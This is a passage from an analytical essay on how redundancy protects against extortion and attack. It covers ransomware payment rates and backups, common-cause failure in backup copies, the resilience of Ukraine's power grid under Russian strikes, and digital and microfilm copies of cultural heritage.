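| Backups, but none recoverable | 78 | 45 | 58% |
| Backups partly recoverable | 87 | 24 | 28% |
| Backups fully recoverable | 122 | 13 | 11% |

The researchers then compared victims with similar revenue, insurance and other circumstances. The odds of paying were about 96 percent lower for victims with fully recoverable backups than for those with no backups, and nearly 60 percent lower for those with partly recoverable backups. This strongly supports the model's main prediction, at least where the backups survive.

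Victims whose backups failed paid the ransom twice as often as victims who had never made backups. Meurs and colleagues suggest that companies with valuable data are more likely to make backups. If so, comparing victims with working backups to victims with none understates how much backups help, because the first group had more to lose. Comparing victims with working backups, 11 percent of whom paid, to victims whose backups failed, 58 percent of whom paid, may overstate it, because a company whose backups survive has probably prepared better in other ways. The effect of a working backup is hard to measure exactly but is clearly large.

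Thirteen victims with full backups still paid, and their average payment was 1.5 million euros, compared with about 51,000 for victims without backups. Some may have paid to keep stolen files private, and others to recover faster. The model assumes that business stops for the same length of time whether the victim pays or restores, but many companies don't know how long restoring will take, and some consider paying to speed up recovery. If restoring takes ten days longer than using the key and each day costs 5,000, the victim in the earlier example would pay up to 75,000 instead of 25,000. The very high average is weak evidence because it comes from so few cases. After allowing for other differences, the researchers found no significant effect of backups on the size of payments.

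Insurance and data theft had the opposite pattern. Insured victims paid more often than uninsured ones (44 percent compared with 24 percent), and victims of confirmed data theft paid more often than others (40 percent compared with 25 percent), but both differences disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Among victims who paid, insurance multiplied the amount by about 2.8. Data theft multiplied it by 4.4 according to the main text and 5.5 according to the abstract; the coefficient in the regression table, 1.49, corresponds to 4.4. The result for insurance fits the chats in which LockBit affiliates quoted victims' insurance policies back to them.

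The samples were not random. More than half of the victims who went to the incident-response company paid, compared with 21 percent of those known only to the police, so the overall rate depends on the mix of cases. One person coded all the data for confidentiality reasons. The researchers also had no measure of the attackers' reputation for handing over working keys, which could affect whether victims paid and how much.

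In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) analysed the same 481 attacks along with 237 published negotiation transcripts. Victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate, and attackers offered them fewer discounts. The researchers had expected these victims to get more discounts because they could refuse to pay. Perhaps victims who can restore their files leave the negotiation before attackers offer a discount. Insurance again had no detectable effect on whether victims paid.

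Most victims who paid got roughly what they paid for. Of 119 payers, three never received a key and eight received one that arrived late or worked only in part. Attackers demanded more money after payment in at least nine cases, nearly always from victims with no usable backups, so backups protect victims who pay as well as those who refuse. One company paid about 10,000 euros, and the attackers then said that this covered only one server and asked for about 1.3 million. The company refused and spent between 2.5 and 3.5 million euros on recovery. The researchers altered these sums slightly to protect the victims.

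### Payment rates in 2025 and 2026

The newest figures come from companies that sell protection against ransomware or services to its victims, and they are less reliable than the Dutch data. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from the backup software company Veeam, covers cases handled by Coveware, a Veeam-owned firm that negotiates with extortionists. The share of Coveware's clients who paid fell from 36 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 19 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. Veeam warns that these cases are not a representative sample of the market.

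Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a payment rate of about 28 percent for 2025, based on data from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Criminals claimed 50 percent more attacks that year than the year before. Lower payment rates had not yet driven attackers away, which is what one would expect from Galinkin's estimate.

The Sophos survey gives a much higher figure because it counts only victims whose data the attackers had encrypted. Of these, 48 percent paid and got data back, and 66 percent restored data from backups, up from 54 percent a year earlier. The two shares add up to 114 percent, so at least 14 percent of these victims did both. Backups are evidently not always complete or quick to restore. Recovery cost victims an average of 1.7 million dollars, excluding any ransom.

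In the Sophos surveys, the share of victims with encrypted data who used backups rose from 56 percent in 2020 to 68 percent in 2024, while the share who paid rose from 26 to 56 percent. Attackers may have become better at choosing victims and applying pressure, or the surveys may have reached different kinds of companies. Backups help the individual victim, but the national and global totals also depend on how attackers respond.

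### Threats to publish

Many attackers now steal files and threaten to publish them. A backup cannot help with this, because the victim still has the files and the harm comes from other people reading them. In the exposure formula, u is 1 however many copies exist. Extra copies can increase the risk of theft, since each is another place to steal the data from.

Estimates of how often attackers steal data vary by source. The Dutch researchers confirmed theft in about one case in five, and noted that many groups falsely claim to have stolen data. Sophos reports that 16 percent of attacks in its 2026 survey involved both encryption and theft. Coveware saw theft in 76 percent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's clients are organizations facing a live extortion demand, while the Sophos figure includes attacks that victims stopped early, which probably explains much of the gap.

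Threats to publish stolen data may not meet Schelling's condition that the victim must believe giving in will avert the harm. Someone who buys a decryption key can test it immediately, but nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. When police in several countries took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found that the group had kept data from victims who had paid for its deletion. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because they assumed it had a strong financial reason to keep its word.

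A case from June 2026 had a similar outcome. A group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market-intelligence company that held them for many other businesses. Someone reportedly paid a ransom to have the records deleted. But a different criminal group had samples of the data and the names of the victims, and it threatened to publish everything unless it was paid too. The details remain unclear, but Icarus had apparently been hacked.

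These doubts lower the amount that a rational victim should pay. Suppose that publication would cost a company 1,000 and has a 0.5 chance of happening if the company refuses to pay. Paying is worth up to 500 if it removes the danger completely, up to 300 if it cuts the chance to 0.2, and nothing if it makes no difference. Coveware's clients seem to have reasoned this way. In the third quarter of 2025, 19 percent of those whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, and by the second quarter of 2026 the share was 15 percent.

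Some victims still pay large ransoms. A group called Silent Ransom has targeted prominent law firms, whose clients' secrets would be especially damaging if revealed, and its members have walked into offices posing as computer technicians. Largely because of a few such payments, the average ransom among Coveware's clients reached 1.88 million dollars in the second quarter of 2026, while the median was 150,000. Coveware has also suggested that attackers may go back to encrypting files because theft alone no longer pays well, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter*. Backups would then matter more again.

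### Damaged backups and the arithmetic of copies

Attackers who rely on encryption can counter backups by destroying them first. Of the 287 Dutch victims in the table above who had backups, fewer than half (122) could restore everything, 87 could restore part and 78 could restore nothing.

Suppose that an owner keeps n copies and that each has a chance p of being lost in an attack. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing them all is

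pⁿ

If each copy fails with probability p = 0.3, two copies both fail with probability 0.09, and four copies all fail with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, which is less than one in a hundred. By this calculation, several fairly unreliable copies are enough.

The losses are rarely independent. Let c be the chance of a common-cause failure that destroys every copy at once. The chance of losing everything is then

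c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If c is 5 percent, the probability that all four copies fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0081, or 0.058, which is about seven times the earlier figure.

| Copies | Chance of losing all, if independent | With a 5 percent common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.050 |

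A fifth copy reduces the risk from 5.8 to 5.2 percent, and further copies cannot bring it below the common-cause risk of 5 percent. Halving the common-cause risk to 2.5 percent reduces the total to about 3.3 percent with the same four copies. After the third or fourth copy, an owner should therefore spend money on separating the copies instead of making more.

For a company, the common cause may be a single administrator's password that opens both the main servers and the backups, or a system that automatically updates every copy and so replaces good files with encrypted ones within minutes. An accident exposes such a weakness only by chance, whereas an attacker with several weeks inside the network will look for it. An owner who estimates c from fires and disk failures will therefore get a value that is too low for extortion.

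The usual remedy is to keep at least one copy offline, where an intruder can't reach it, or in storage that needs different credentials. Galinkin thinks the most promising way to make ransomware unprofitable is off-site backups, encouraged by government incentives. An offline copy is usually older than a connected one, so restoring from it loses more recent work. It also needs testing, because intruders who have been in a network for 43 days may have left a way back in on every copy made during that time.

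### State registers

A government's registers of people, land and companies are a tempting target for an enemy because they record who is a citizen and who owns what. A state can lose them to missiles or occupation as well as to hackers. Estonia, which borders Russia and has run most of its public services online for years, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to set up a "data embassy". Estonia keeps copies of its most important registers on servers in a Luxembourg government data centre, and the agreement gives the premises legal protection similar to an embassy's. If an invader seized every server in Tallinn, Estonia would still have a record abroad of who owned the country's houses.

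Distance protects the copies from being lost together in a physical event, such as a war on Estonian territory, but it protects them less from a digital one. If the same officials can change the data in both places with the same credentials, a hacker who steals those credentials can too.

Ukraine had to make similar arrangements in a hurry. Its law kept government data off public cloud services until parliament changed it a week before the Russian invasion of February 2022. The government then moved large amounts of data to cloud servers elsewhere in Europe. In June 2022, Microsoft, which hosted some of the data, reported that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a government data centre early in the war and that the state had kept operating.

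On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack shut down registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, including those for births, marriages, companies and property. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia. A pro-Russian hacking group claimed it had also deleted the backups, including copies on servers in Poland. The ministry brought the registers back in stages over the following weeks, so either the claim was false or the hackers had missed a copy. Backups saved the records but did not keep the service running, so notaries could not complete many property sales while officials restored the registers.

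## Redundant power, water and communications

Ukraine's justice ministry could restore its registers from a surviving copy, but a day without heating cannot be made up later. People need power, water and phone service at particular times, so protecting these services means keeping them running or restoring them quickly.

An attacker can put pressure on every household in a city by cutting its electricity, without hitting any homes. Tower blocks need electricity to pump water to the upper floors, circulate hot water through the radiators and run the lifts. Residents' phones work only while the nearest mast has power. In December 2025, blackouts of 12 to 18 hours cut heat and water to whole apartment blocks in several regions of Ukraine, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine faces freezing winter under fire* (2025). "People can survive without electricity for a time, but not without heat," a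 local doctor said. Elderly and disabled residents could not leave high-rise buildings because the lifts had stopped.

An attacker can threaten residents through their power supply. Redundancy can protect them because electricity from one source is as good as electricity from another. If a second line or a basement generator takes over, destroying a transformer does not hurt the people who depended on it.

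### The single-loss rule

Grid engineers plan by the N−1 rule, which requires the system to keep working after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW) at its busiest hour. Two 100 MW lines satisfy the rule, and so do three 50 MW lines, because any two of them can carry the load. The total capacity is 200 MW with two lines and 150 MW with three, and six 20 MW lines would need only 120 MW. A system of many small parts therefore needs less spare capacity, although small parts usually cost more per megawatt.

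The rule assumes that faults come one at a time. If each of the three 50 MW lines is out 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will be out together for less than three hours a year. But an attacker can hit all three on the same night. *Energy System Resilience*, a February 2026 study by the International Energy Agency, reports that Ukraine's pre-war plans for single failures and brief outages proved inadequate against sustained attacks. Losing even one line leaves the town with exactly the 100 MW it needs and no margin, so engineers have to repair that line before anything else fails.

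Fast repairs depend on stored spares, especially for parts that take a long time to make. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are often built to order for one site. A company with 20 transformers of 20 different designs needs 20 spares to be sure of replacing any one of them, but only four if the transformers share four designs. Austria's grid operator has reduced its range to four designs, partly for this reason. Ukraine inherited many kinds of Soviet-era equipment, and many donated parts did not fit without extra engineering. Two large transformers from Lithuania worked immediately because its grid had used the same Soviet voltages. The Razumkov Centre (2026), a Ukrainian think tank, reports that officials credited equipment reserves with making rapid repairs possible, in some cases ahead of schedule.

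Small generators near users keep working when the lines from distant power stations are down. But a district can run cut off from the grid, which engineers call islanding, only if it can balance its own supply and demand from moment to moment and has at least one source that can start without outside power. Ordinary rooftop solar panels switch off when the grid fails, to protect repair crews, unless the owner has equipment for running them in isolation. By contrast, Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann (2026) note in *Lessons from last winter*, an analysis of Ukraine's energy system, that many of the country's small generators operate only in isolation and supply nothing to the wider grid.

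### Why repair time matters as much as damage

The service that people lose in an attack is roughly

capacity lost × days to restore it

A strike that disables 1,000 MW for two days causes a loss of 2,000 megawatt-days. A strike that disables 100 MW and takes 60 days to repair causes a loss of 6,000, three times as much from a tenth of the capacity. These are upper estimates, which are accurate only if people needed all the lost capacity and none of it returned until the last day. If repairs restore it at a steady rate, the loss is half as large.

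Repair time matters just as much when attacks continue for months. If attackers disable 100 MW every day and each repair takes 40 days, about 4,000 MW will be out of service at any time after the first 40 days. The table shows what happens if the grid also has 1,000 MW of spare capacity.

| Change | Capacity disabled per day | Days to repair | Out of service at any time | Shortage after using the spare capacity |
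|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 MW | 40 | 4,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Half the damage | 50 MW | 40 | 2,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Half the repair time | 100 MW | 20 | 2,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Both | 50 MW | 20 | 1,000 MW | 0 |

Halving either the damage or the repair time cuts the shortage by two thirds, because the spare capacity then covers a larger share of the loss. These numbers are close to Ukraine's. The acting energy minister, Artem Nekrasov, said in Interfax-Ukraine's *As of Dec, energy companies restore half of 8 GW of generation* (2025) that Russia had damaged 8,000 MW in the three months of autumn, nearly 90 MW a day. Ukraine had restored about half of it by December. The government had planned to start the heating season with 1,000 MW in reserve.

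Repair times vary widely. The IEA gives 8 to 48 hours for a single damaged transmission tower, five to six weeks for rebuilding an overhead line, and two to three months for a fault in an undersea cable. The head of DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, says in Novyny.LIVE's *Blackouts, frost, and a power system on the brink* (2025) that a coal-fired power station takes years to restore after an attack and a wind farm takes days.

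An attacker can do more harm by choosing targets that take longer to repair. Stubbe and colleagues report that Russia mostly attacked Ukraine's high-voltage grid in the first winter of its campaign, but from the winter of 2023–24 it also attacked turbines and boilers, which take longer to restore. Russian forces also strike the same site twice in quick succession, which endangers repair crews and slows them down. Fast repair protects the public, but it partly depends on exposing energy workers to attack. More than 300 Ukrainian energy workers have died since 2022.

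### Ukraine's grid since October 2022

Russia began its nationwide strikes on Ukraine's power system in October 2022. Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW), or 38,000 MW, of dispatchable capacity, meaning the output available from power stations that operators can turn up on demand. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) traces the decline from that level. The last line of the table comes from Stubbe and colleagues, whose figure also excludes wind and solar power.

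| Period | Capacity available |
|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 38 GW |
| After the first year of war | 19 GW |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| Before the winter of 2024–25 | 15 GW |
| October 2025, government expectation | 17.6 GW |
| Winter of 2025–26 | 10.5 to 12 GW |

Some of Ukraine's early loss of generating capacity was due to occupation, which repairs could not reverse. Later figures reflect both strikes and repairs. Over the winter of 2025–26, Russia damaged or destroyed about 9 GW, more than half of what had been available beforehand, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026) by the Polish research centre OSW. Repairs restored some capacity during the same period. Green Deal Ukraina's *Winter Outlook 2025/2026* (2026) estimates a net gain of about 1.4 GW in a single month around the turn of the year.

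Demand reached 18 GW in the cold spells. Ukraine had 11 GW of its own capacity and about 2 GW of imports, which left it 5 GW short at the busiest hours, more than a quarter of demand.

Ukraine could import electricity because it had connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022. Imports supplied about 20 percent of its electricity over the winter, but for a time it did not use all its import capacity because a legal limit on wholesale prices made selling to Ukraine unattractive. After the government raised the limit on 17 January 2026, average imports rose from 775 MW to over 1,700 MW, according to Stubbe and colleagues. Bottlenecks inside Ukraine kept some of this power from reaching the east, where outages were usually worst.

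Ukrainian companies and cities also commissioned about 1.5 GW of small, distributed gas-fired plants in 2024 and 2025, according to *Winter Outlook 2025* (2025), a forecast by the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainians face tough weeks as Russia targets power sector during freeze* (2026) reports another 1.5 GW of solar capacity added in 2025, although solar panels produce little in winter. Stubbe and colleagues estimate that an additional 1 GW of panels could have reduced the shortfall in January 2026 by at most 10 percent. DTEK spread batteries over six sites that together can power 600,000 homes for two hours, which helps with the evening peak but not with a week-long shortage.

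The IEA reports that Russia has damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralised generating capacity but only 7 percent of its distributed capacity. This is good evidence that dispersal works, though the gap probably overstates the effect. Many small plants are new and do not appear on the Soviet-era maps that Russia has used to choose targets. Russia also had little reason to fire missiles at them while large power stations were still standing. Russia would attack small plants more if they supplied all of Ukraine's electricity, but it would need to hit a hundred 2 MW units to do the damage of one hit on a 200 MW unit.

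Hardening gave limited protection. Sandbags, wire cages of stones, nets and concrete walls reduce the damage from indirect hits by about half. Only an underground or heavily reinforced building can withstand a direct missile strike, and Ukraine has built few of them because adding such protection to an existing site is slow and expensive. Most sites therefore still depend on air defence. Crews can usually repair the damage from drones that get through within hours, but only Patriot missiles can stop Russian ballistic missiles, and OSW expects Patriots to be scarce.

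The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, credits the grid's survival to this combination of defence, hardening, decentralisation and fast repair. Russian restraint also contributed. Ukraine's three working nuclear power stations supply 7.7 GW, about two thirds of the capacity running last winter, and Russia has not struck them as it has other power plants. *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* describes how Ukraine's leaders successfully relied on deterrence to protect these plants, betting that Russia would leave them alone because an attack would cross a clear red line for other governments.

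Outages were still severe. In the regions surveyed, they averaged almost 12 hours a day on 8 February 2026 and less than 2 hours by early March. During one severe frost, people in Kyiv had electricity for only 1.5 to 2 hours a day, according to energy ministry figures reported by Egypt Independent. Annual totals are less certain. The IEA says that households went without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, about a fifth of the year. But REACH (2025), a humanitarian research group, found that nationwide rolling blackouts like those of earlier years did not occur for most of 2025. The IEA's figure may cover only the worst-affected areas, or it may be for 2024.

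The strikes have continued into a fifth winter. DTEK reconnected nearly 8 million households in November 2026, its highest monthly total of the war, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). That total must include many homes more than once, since nearly 4 million of the reconnections were in the Odesa region, which had only about 2.3 million inhabitants before the invasion. DiXi Group forecasts about 290 hours of electricity shortage between November and March if the weather is mild and Russia does no significant new damage to power stations, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026). With heavier attacks, the forecast rises to about 2,464 hours, or 68 percent of the period.

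### What the bombardment extracted

Russia had several reasons to attack the grid. Power cuts slow arms factories and railways and hurt civilians. Stubbe and colleagues suggest that Russia at first avoided destroying equipment because it hoped to use the grid after occupying the country. Russia also made demands, and in November 2022 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Ukraine's leaders could end their people's suffering by meeting them. Nekrasov thinks the main aim by late 2025 was to spread panic, break resistance and divide society.

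Russia has done enormous harm to Ukraine, but Ukraine has not met its main demands. In November 2026, Ukrainian officials were still running Sloviansk, a city in the part of the Donetsk region that Russia wants Ukraine to hand over, according to UA.News' *Russia has attacked energy infrastructure, causing power outages in eight regions* (2026). The clearest agreement about energy was a pause in strikes in the spring of 2025, which benefited both sides because Ukraine had been hitting Russian oil refineries.

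The best-known study of coercive bombing, *Bombing to Win* by the political scientist Robert Pape (1996), would predict this. Pape analysed more than thirty air campaigns and argued that bombers rarely win concessions by hurting an enemy's civilians, economy or leaders, and do best when they wreck its plan for fighting the war. He calls this denial, meaning convincing the enemy that it will fail on the battlefield. (Snyder used the word for a way of deterring attacks.) In a later article, Pape wrote that punishment, the most common strategy in the history of strategic bombing, is "rarely, if ever, effective".

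Critics dispute both Pape's cases and his categories. An Air University essay that shares the title of his book, *Bombing to Win*, argues that punishment ended the war against Japan. The American firebombing of Tokyo killed an estimated 100,000 civilians and drove a seventh of the population out of the city. The essay concedes that accounts conflict over whether the target was the Japanese people or the small workshops that supplied the war industry. War on the Rocks reports that other scholars have called Pape's categories too mechanistic. The categories are hard to apply in Ukraine, where one strike on a substation can darken homes and stop a drone factory.

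A study of bombing campaigns also leaves out cases where a government gave in to a threat before any bombs fell. Pape's finding is therefore strong evidence that continuing to punish civilians rarely works, but weaker evidence about how often the threat alone succeeds.

It is also hard to tell how much redundancy contributed to Ukraine's refusal. Russia was demanding territory and control over the country's future. Under the exposure formula, refusing a demand that large is the better choice even when the expected damage is very high, so Ukraine might have held out with far fewer generators. The worst weeks in Kyiv support this view, because backup supplies had failed for much of the city and the government still didn't concede. But Ukraine has never had to decide while the whole country was without power and water for weeks. Redundancy helped prevent that, and it reduced suffering.

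In early 2026, Ukraine's neighbours Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop selling it electricity unless Russian oil began flowing again through a pipeline that had shut down after a Russian strike. Hungary supplied nearly half of Ukraine's electricity imports in February and Slovakia 18 percent. Since imports met about a fifth of consumption, the two countries could have cut off roughly 14 percent of Ukraine's electricity. OSW reports that neither restricted its exports, although Slovakia ended an agreement on emergency help that Ukraine had seldom used.

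This was closer to hard bargaining than to extortion, because Hungary was threatening to withdraw only electricity that it had itself offered. Still, relying on someone else for a backup gives them leverage. The same countries' threat to stop petrol and diesel deliveries gave them little leverage, because the volumes were small and Ukraine could easily buy from others.

### Where redundancy fails

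District heating was the weakest part of Ukraine's system last winter. In many Ukrainian cities, large plants heat water and pump it through underground pipes to thousands of buildings. Heat is hard to send over long distances, so a city can't import it from another country when its own plants fail. In Kyiv, outages lasting several days left about 6,000 of the city's roughly 11,000 apartment blocks without heating several times, affecting around 2 million people. In February the destruction of one plant permanently cut off heat to about 1,100 blocks.

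Besides repairing the plant, engineers had to drain the pipes inside buildings to stop them freezing, and old pipes often burst when hot water returned. Residents who turn to electric heaters add demand to a grid that is already short of power.

Small plants can also help if a city installs them in time. Kharkiv, close to the front line, used heat pumps, mobile boiler houses and small units that produce both heat and electricity, and the IEA judges that it was better prepared than Kyiv. But boiler houses are still targets, and Russian forces had attacked over 800 of them by the end of 2024.

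Some parts of a water supply are also easier to back up than others. Pumps need only electricity, and at one utility in southern Ukraine, batteries and solar panels kept them running through a blackout of about 12 hours in January 2026. The panels met only about 17 percent of demand over ten winter days, so the batteries mostly stored power from the grid and would have run out in a much longer blackout. Generators can't replace a treatment works, a main pipeline or a reservoir. When the Kakhovka Dam was destroyed in June 2023, towns and farms across southern Ukraine lost the reservoir that had supplied them.

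High-voltage transformers are also difficult to protect because the world makes too few of them. Nekrasov said Russia was knocking out an average of 60 transformers of all kinds a month in late 2025. Manufacturers have long waiting lists, and attacks are using up the remaining Soviet-era stock that fits Ukraine's grid. DTEK sent teams to look for used equipment at closed power stations in the European Union. Stubbe and colleagues recommend expanding production in Ukraine and putting the most important parts of some substations underground. They estimate that a fully underground substation costs about three times as much as an ordinary one, and nobody has yet built one at Ukraine's highest voltage.

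Shared software can undo the benefit of dispersal through common-cause failure, because thousands of separate machines may depend on the same control system. An hour before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which cut off a German energy company's remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines at many different sites. Phone networks have the same weakness. In December 2023 a cyberattack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million subscribers without damaging its masts.

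Emergency services need ways to reach people besides phone alerts. Ukraine also uses sirens, battery-powered radios, printed notices and visits by local staff. Power companies need a fallback that does not rely on their control software. When hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, the companies restored it within hours by sending staff to operate substation switches by hand.

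## Digital records and physical replicas of cultural heritage

A spare transformer fully replaces a lost one, but a copy of a manuscript or a church provides only part of what people wanted from the original. A working backup of a company's files brings u, the share of a loss that the victim cannot restore, close to zero. For a painting, u may stay close to one however good the copy is. Most cultural heritage falls between these extremes, and how much its owners can restore after an attack depends on what they recorded beforehand.

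### What each kind of record keeps

A catalogue entry is the cheapest record. It gives an object's name, size, date and owner, which helps police recognise the object if a thief tries to sell it, but this is not enough information to rebuild it.

A photograph adds the object's appearance, from one side and in one light. The width of wall that a single pixel covers is

distance × pixel width / focal length

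From ten metres away, a camera with a 50 mm lens and pixels 0.005 mm wide covers 1 mm of wall with each pixel, so its photographs do not show chisel marks much finer than that.

Photogrammetry builds a three-dimensional model from overlapping photographs. Software finds the same point, such as a chip in a column, in several photographs, calculates each camera's position, and places the point where the lines of sight cross. It also works with old photographs. After the Taliban blew up the two giant Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan in March 2001, Armin Gruen and colleagues at ETH Zurich in Switzerland modelled the larger one from photographs that an Austrian surveyor had taken in 1970. Photogrammetry cannot recover surfaces that don't appear in the photographs, and it needs at least one known distance to set the scale.

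Many laser scanners measure distance by sending out a pulse of light, timing its return, and multiplying half of that time by the speed of light. To place a point to within 5 mm, a scanner must time the pulse to about 33 trillionths of a second. The art historian Andrew Tallon scanned Notre-Dame in Paris from more than 50 positions and collected over a billion points. Years later, in April 2019, a fire destroyed the cathedral's spire and medieval roof. The carpenters who rebuilt the roof also used a survey of its oak frame that two architects had made by hand in 2014. The cathedral reopened in December 2024.

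Scans and photographs miss whatever lies beneath the surface, such as the ground layer that differs between the Kenwood Vermeer and the nearly identical painting in Philadelphia. A physical sample can show where builders quarried the stone, what they mixed into the mortar or paint, and when they felled the trees for timber. Sampling does a little damage, and each sample represents only the spot it came from.

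Builders use all of these records to reconstruct an object, and can bring back its size, place and function. The original material, with several centuries of wear and repairs, is lost except for any salvaged pieces they can reuse.

### Works that survive in any correct copy

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why copying works for some art forms and fails for others. He called a work autographic if even its most exact duplicate does not count as genuine. Paintings are autographic, while novels are allographic, meaning that any correct copy is the novel itself, whoever printed it.

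Goodman thought that novels and music can be copied without losing the work, unlike paintings, because they have a notation. An alphabet or a musical score separates the features a copy must have, such as the order of the letters, from those that may vary, such as the typeface. Painting has no such notation, so nobody can list the features a copyist may ignore. Someone who threatens to burn a Vermeer is therefore threatening the work itself, whereas burning the manuscript of a published novel would destroy a relic and leave the novel intact.

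Dispersal can protect some works that copying can't. Etchings are autographic too, because only prints from the artist's own plate are genuine, but there may be a hundred genuine prints of the same image. If each hangs in a different museum, an extortionist with one print can threaten only a small part of what people value.

Goodman's test gives a yes or a no, whereas u is a fraction. A superb reproduction of *The Guitar Player* would let people study the composition and enjoy some of what Vermeer painted, even though it is not a Vermeer. The test therefore identifies which goods a copy can replace completely, but not how much a copy of the others is worth. Three hard cases show what else matters.

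The libraries of Timbuktu, a centre of Islamic learning in northern Mali, hold manuscripts whose margins record events such as earthquakes in the fifteenth century. Each volume is both a text that can be copied and a unique object. A scribe who copies only the main text preserves the written work but loses the notes about the earthquakes. A photograph of the whole page keeps both, but not the evidence in the ink and paper that might help a later scholar work out when someone added a note.

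Worshippers need a building in a particular place, where their neighbours also pray. The Great Mosque of Djenné, south-west of Timbuktu, has mud-brick walls that the townspeople replaster every year, so its outer surface is never old. If it collapsed, a scan would help the masons rebuild it, and prayer there could resume. But a scan would not give worshippers a place for Friday prayers in the meantime, and it would be of little use if the congregation had scattered.

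Carpenters have rebuilt Ise, Japan's most sacred Shinto shrine, on an adjoining plot roughly every 20 years since 690, apart from a gap of more than a century during civil wars. They last did so in 2013, and the next rebuilding is due in 2033. Burning the main hall would destroy timber at most 20 years old, which the priests already know how to replace. Ise depends more on its carpenters, its rituals and a supply of large cypress trees, so an attacker who understood this would threaten those instead.

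### Copying documents before and after disaster

German archivists have photographed important documents on microfilm since 1961, and since the mid-1970s the government has stored the films in the Barbarastollen, a disused silver mine near Freiburg under 230 metres of rock. *Errichtung und Betrieb eines „digitalen Barbarastollens“ zum Schutz von Kulturgut* (2026), a study by the German parliament's research service, reports about 1.3 billion images in more than 1,600 steel containers. The films should last at least 500 years, and Hankmann explains in *Missing Link* that reading them takes only light and a magnifying glass.

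Most of the film is black and white because colour film decays faster, but since 2010 archivists have used colour for maps and charters where the colour carries information. They choose documents mainly for their content, and two thirds of the material comes from state sources, so the store holds far more about government than about everyday life. It can also cover only a small part of any one collection. The historical archive of the industrial firm Krupp deposited about 2,200 rolls of film in 2022, which cover 8 percent of its holdings (Springer 2025, *Im Kriegsfall Kulturgut in Kopie*).

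In March 2009, Cologne's city archive collapsed beside a subway construction site. About ten million images of the archive's documents were safe in the Barbarastollen mine. A year later archivists began putting digitised security films online, where anyone can read them. Hankmann writes that nobody had to open any of the containers, so the scans presumably came from duplicate films stored elsewhere. Historians can still use the contents of documents that the collapse destroyed.

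East Germany ran a similar programme on acetate film, which it kept at Ferch, near Potsdam. Damp and warmth in storage made some of the films mouldy and unreadable. In the 1990s archivists copied the surviving ones, about 244 million images, onto polyester film and moved them to the Barbarastollen.

Microfilm is disappearing from the market. In *Der digitale Barbarastollen* (early 2026), Michael Hollmann, the president of Germany's Federal Archives, proposes a digital successor with four identical stores at four sites, cut off from the internet and continually synchronised. The four sites would protect the data well against fire or bombing, but synchronisation would leave all the stores open to a single ransomware attack unless they kept older versions that nobody can overwrite. Digital storage also costs more to maintain than film in a mine, since owners must replace the hardware every few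 years.

Two academics in the United States and one in Italy founded Saving Ukrainian Cultural Heritage Online (SUCHO) on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, to back up the websites and digitised collections of Ukrainian museums, libraries and archives. Servers "can get destroyed just like buildings and monuments," one founder said in the Internet Archive's *Volunteers Rally to Archive Ukrainian Web Sites* (2022). Within three weeks more than 1,200 volunteers had saved 10 terabytes of data. By June they had 50 terabytes from over 5,000 websites, according to SUCHO.

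The project's database, which opened to the public in February 2025, covers 1,345 institutions. Its front page gives an "online status" of 1,959 out of 2,197 as of November 2024, which is probably the number of sites still working. If so, about one in nine had gone offline, and SUCHO may hold the best remaining copy of some of them. The volunteers could save only what institutions had already put online. A web archive also cannot protect buildings, and Ukraine's culture ministry had counted 1,783 damaged or destroyed heritage sites by May 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *1,783 Cultural Heritage Sites Damaged or Destroyed Since Russia's Full-Scale Invasion* (2026).

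Militants linked to al-Qaida occupied Timbuktu in 2012. Staff of the state-owned Ahmed Baba Institute moved its original manuscripts out of the city because they had digitised only 20 percent of the collection. They packed the manuscripts into crates at night and sent them by donkey cart, boat and bus to Bamako, the capital, which took a month. The militants destroyed more than 4,000 manuscripts, but the staff saved about 28,000, AP (2025) reported when the first crates were flown home in August 2025. If the destroyed manuscripts were typical of the collection, images would exist of about 800 of them.

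Private owners rescued far more. *Where We’re Working*, by the Hill Museum & Manuscript Library (HMML) in Minnesota, puts the number at over 200,000 manuscripts from some 36 libraries, in an effort led by the librarian Abdel Kader Haidara. AP gives a later estimate of 377,000, all still in Bamako. Other families hid their manuscripts in Timbuktu, as their ancestors had done when Moroccan and French armies arrived. Moving or hiding manuscripts protects the objects as well as the text, but both carry risks. Bamako's humid air threatens the paper, which is one reason the institute's manuscripts went back to Timbuktu, where militants attacked again in June 2025.

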